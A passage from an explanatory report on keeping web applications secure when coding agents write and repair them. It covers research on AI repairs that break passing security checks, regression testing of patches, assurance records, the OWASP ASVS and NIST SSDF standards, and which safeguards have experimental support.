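A successful repair can damage a protection elsewhere. *Does Fixing Break Security?* measured this in code that configures cloud servers and networks. The models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote the configurations. A scanner reported any problems, and each model had up to five attempts to fix them.

In 13.8% of the 5,968 runs, a repair caused at least one security check that had passed to fail. One check can apply to several resources, so this figure would include a repair that removed encryption from only one of two encrypted storage buckets. A stricter count includes only checks that went from passing for every resource to failing for every resource, which happened in 3.3% of runs. The paper treats the strict figure as the more defensible estimate, but it leaves out cases like the unencrypted bucket, which is a real security loss.

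Most of the regressions (79.0%) occurred when the model restructured the configuration instead of making a small correction. Repairs that caused a regression changed an average of 140 lines, compared with 54 for other repairs. Later repairs reversed 36.6% of the regressions, usually on the next attempt, but many checks switched repeatedly between passing and failing.

The paper recommends stopping after three repairs. The average share of passing checks rose from 73.2% to 83.1% over those three repairs, reached 83.4% after the fourth and fell to 82.6% after the fifth. The drop is weak evidence that later repairs do harm, because runs ended once they passed every check, so the later averages cover only the more difficult runs. Instead of stopping after three repairs, a developer can keep the best version so far and reject any repair that makes a passing check fail. The paper proposes a similar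 rule to protect passing checks but doesn't test it.

These rates don't apply directly to web applications, and both models are now old. But fixes also weakened protections in some of the audited live web applications.

Rerunning old attacks after every repair helps prevent later changes from reopening a flaw. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a repair system that first checks whether a new patch blocks the original attack, then looks for ways around the patch. Each one it finds becomes another attack that the final version must block. The system also checks that existing features still work. If the patch breaks a feature and the agent revises the patch, the system restarts the checks from the beginning, so the revision can't reopen the original flaw unnoticed.

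The billing company could do the same with its permission test. If someone finds that Bob can read Alice's invoice through an export route, the developers add that exact request to the tests and keep it there after the bug is fixed.

### Recording why the application is secure

After many changes, a team may have hundreds of passing tests and no clear account of what they establish. Assurance is a recorded argument that an application meets its stated requirements, supported by evidence that somebody else can check. A short record for the billing application might look like this:

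| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Users can read an invoice only if their company owns it |
| Argument | The database enforces ownership, and tests cover every route that returns invoice data |
| Evidence | The row-level rule, the permission file and the test results for this version of the code |
| Approval | The person who confirmed the policy, and the date |
| Known gaps | The tests don't cover invoices shared with outside accountants |

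The record makes gaps easier to see. If the only evidence is a clean Semgrep scan, a reviewer can point out that Semgrep rarely detects missing ownership checks. An agent's statement that it has "reviewed access control" counts as evidence only if it comes with something a person or program can check.

Test results apply only to the version tested. If an agent changes the application 20 times in a day, the build should rerun the tests after each change. A person needs to approve the policy again only when the policy or its enforcement changes.

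#### Two standards for choosing requirements

OWASP's *Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* lists security requirements for web applications. arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* reports that version 5.0.0 came out in May 2025 and that teams can use its requirements directly in code reviews and tests. This version has about 350 requirements in 17 categories, according to Intertek's *OWASP Release Version 5.0 of the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*.

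A requirement's number can change meaning between versions, so OWASP recommends including the version, in the form `v5.0.0-` followed by the number. This is especially useful in instructions for an agent, which might otherwise follow an older version from its training data. A team also has to translate general requirements into its own rules. For example, a requirement to restrict access to data doesn't specify whether Dan may edit Alice's invoice.

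NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025) describes the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) as a set of high-level practices that organizations can add to their existing software development process. Version 1.2 is a draft from December 2025. In May 2026, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page still listed version 1.1, from February 2022, as final. NIST's July 2024 supplement on AI covers the development of AI models, not the use of coding agents to write web applications.

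A team could use ASVS to decide what the billing application must do, and the SSDF to decide who reviews changes and how to handle newly discovered flaws. Following either standard doesn't prove that an application is secure.

### Which measures have experimental support?

The table separates what researchers have tested from what seems sensible but remains untested on agents' work.

| Measure | Evidence |
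|---|---|
| Rejecting changes that add scanner findings | One comparison on small programs; it stopped visible degradation but not hidden losses |
| Protecting named security elements | The same comparison, as part of a system with several other safeguards |
| Returning failed security tests to the agent | In the PRECEPT study, agents repaired 86% of the code after seeing the failed tests |
| Testing repairs for both attacks and legitimate use | The study of 46 access-control flaws found faulty repairs that an attack test alone would miss |
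| Testing every route with several callers | OWASP recommends a similar test; no experiment measured its effect on agents |
| Denying access by default, row-level rules and the other structural defences | Engineering judgment; the better results with FastAPI than with Next.js are indirect support for built-in protections |
| Locking passing checks during repair | A proposal in the infrastructure study, without a test |
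| Requiring human approval for policy changes | Engineering judgment; no measured detection rate |
| Following ASVS or the SSDF | Engineering judgment; no comparison of agents' code with and without them |

To test the unproven measures, researchers could give agents the same long series of feature requests in several copies of one web application. One copy would have only functional tests, a second would add the permission test, and a third would add row-level rules to both. The researchers would then attack every route using callers and records the agents had never seen. They would also need to count broken features and the time people spent on approvals, because developers may switch off a check that blocks too much legitimate work.
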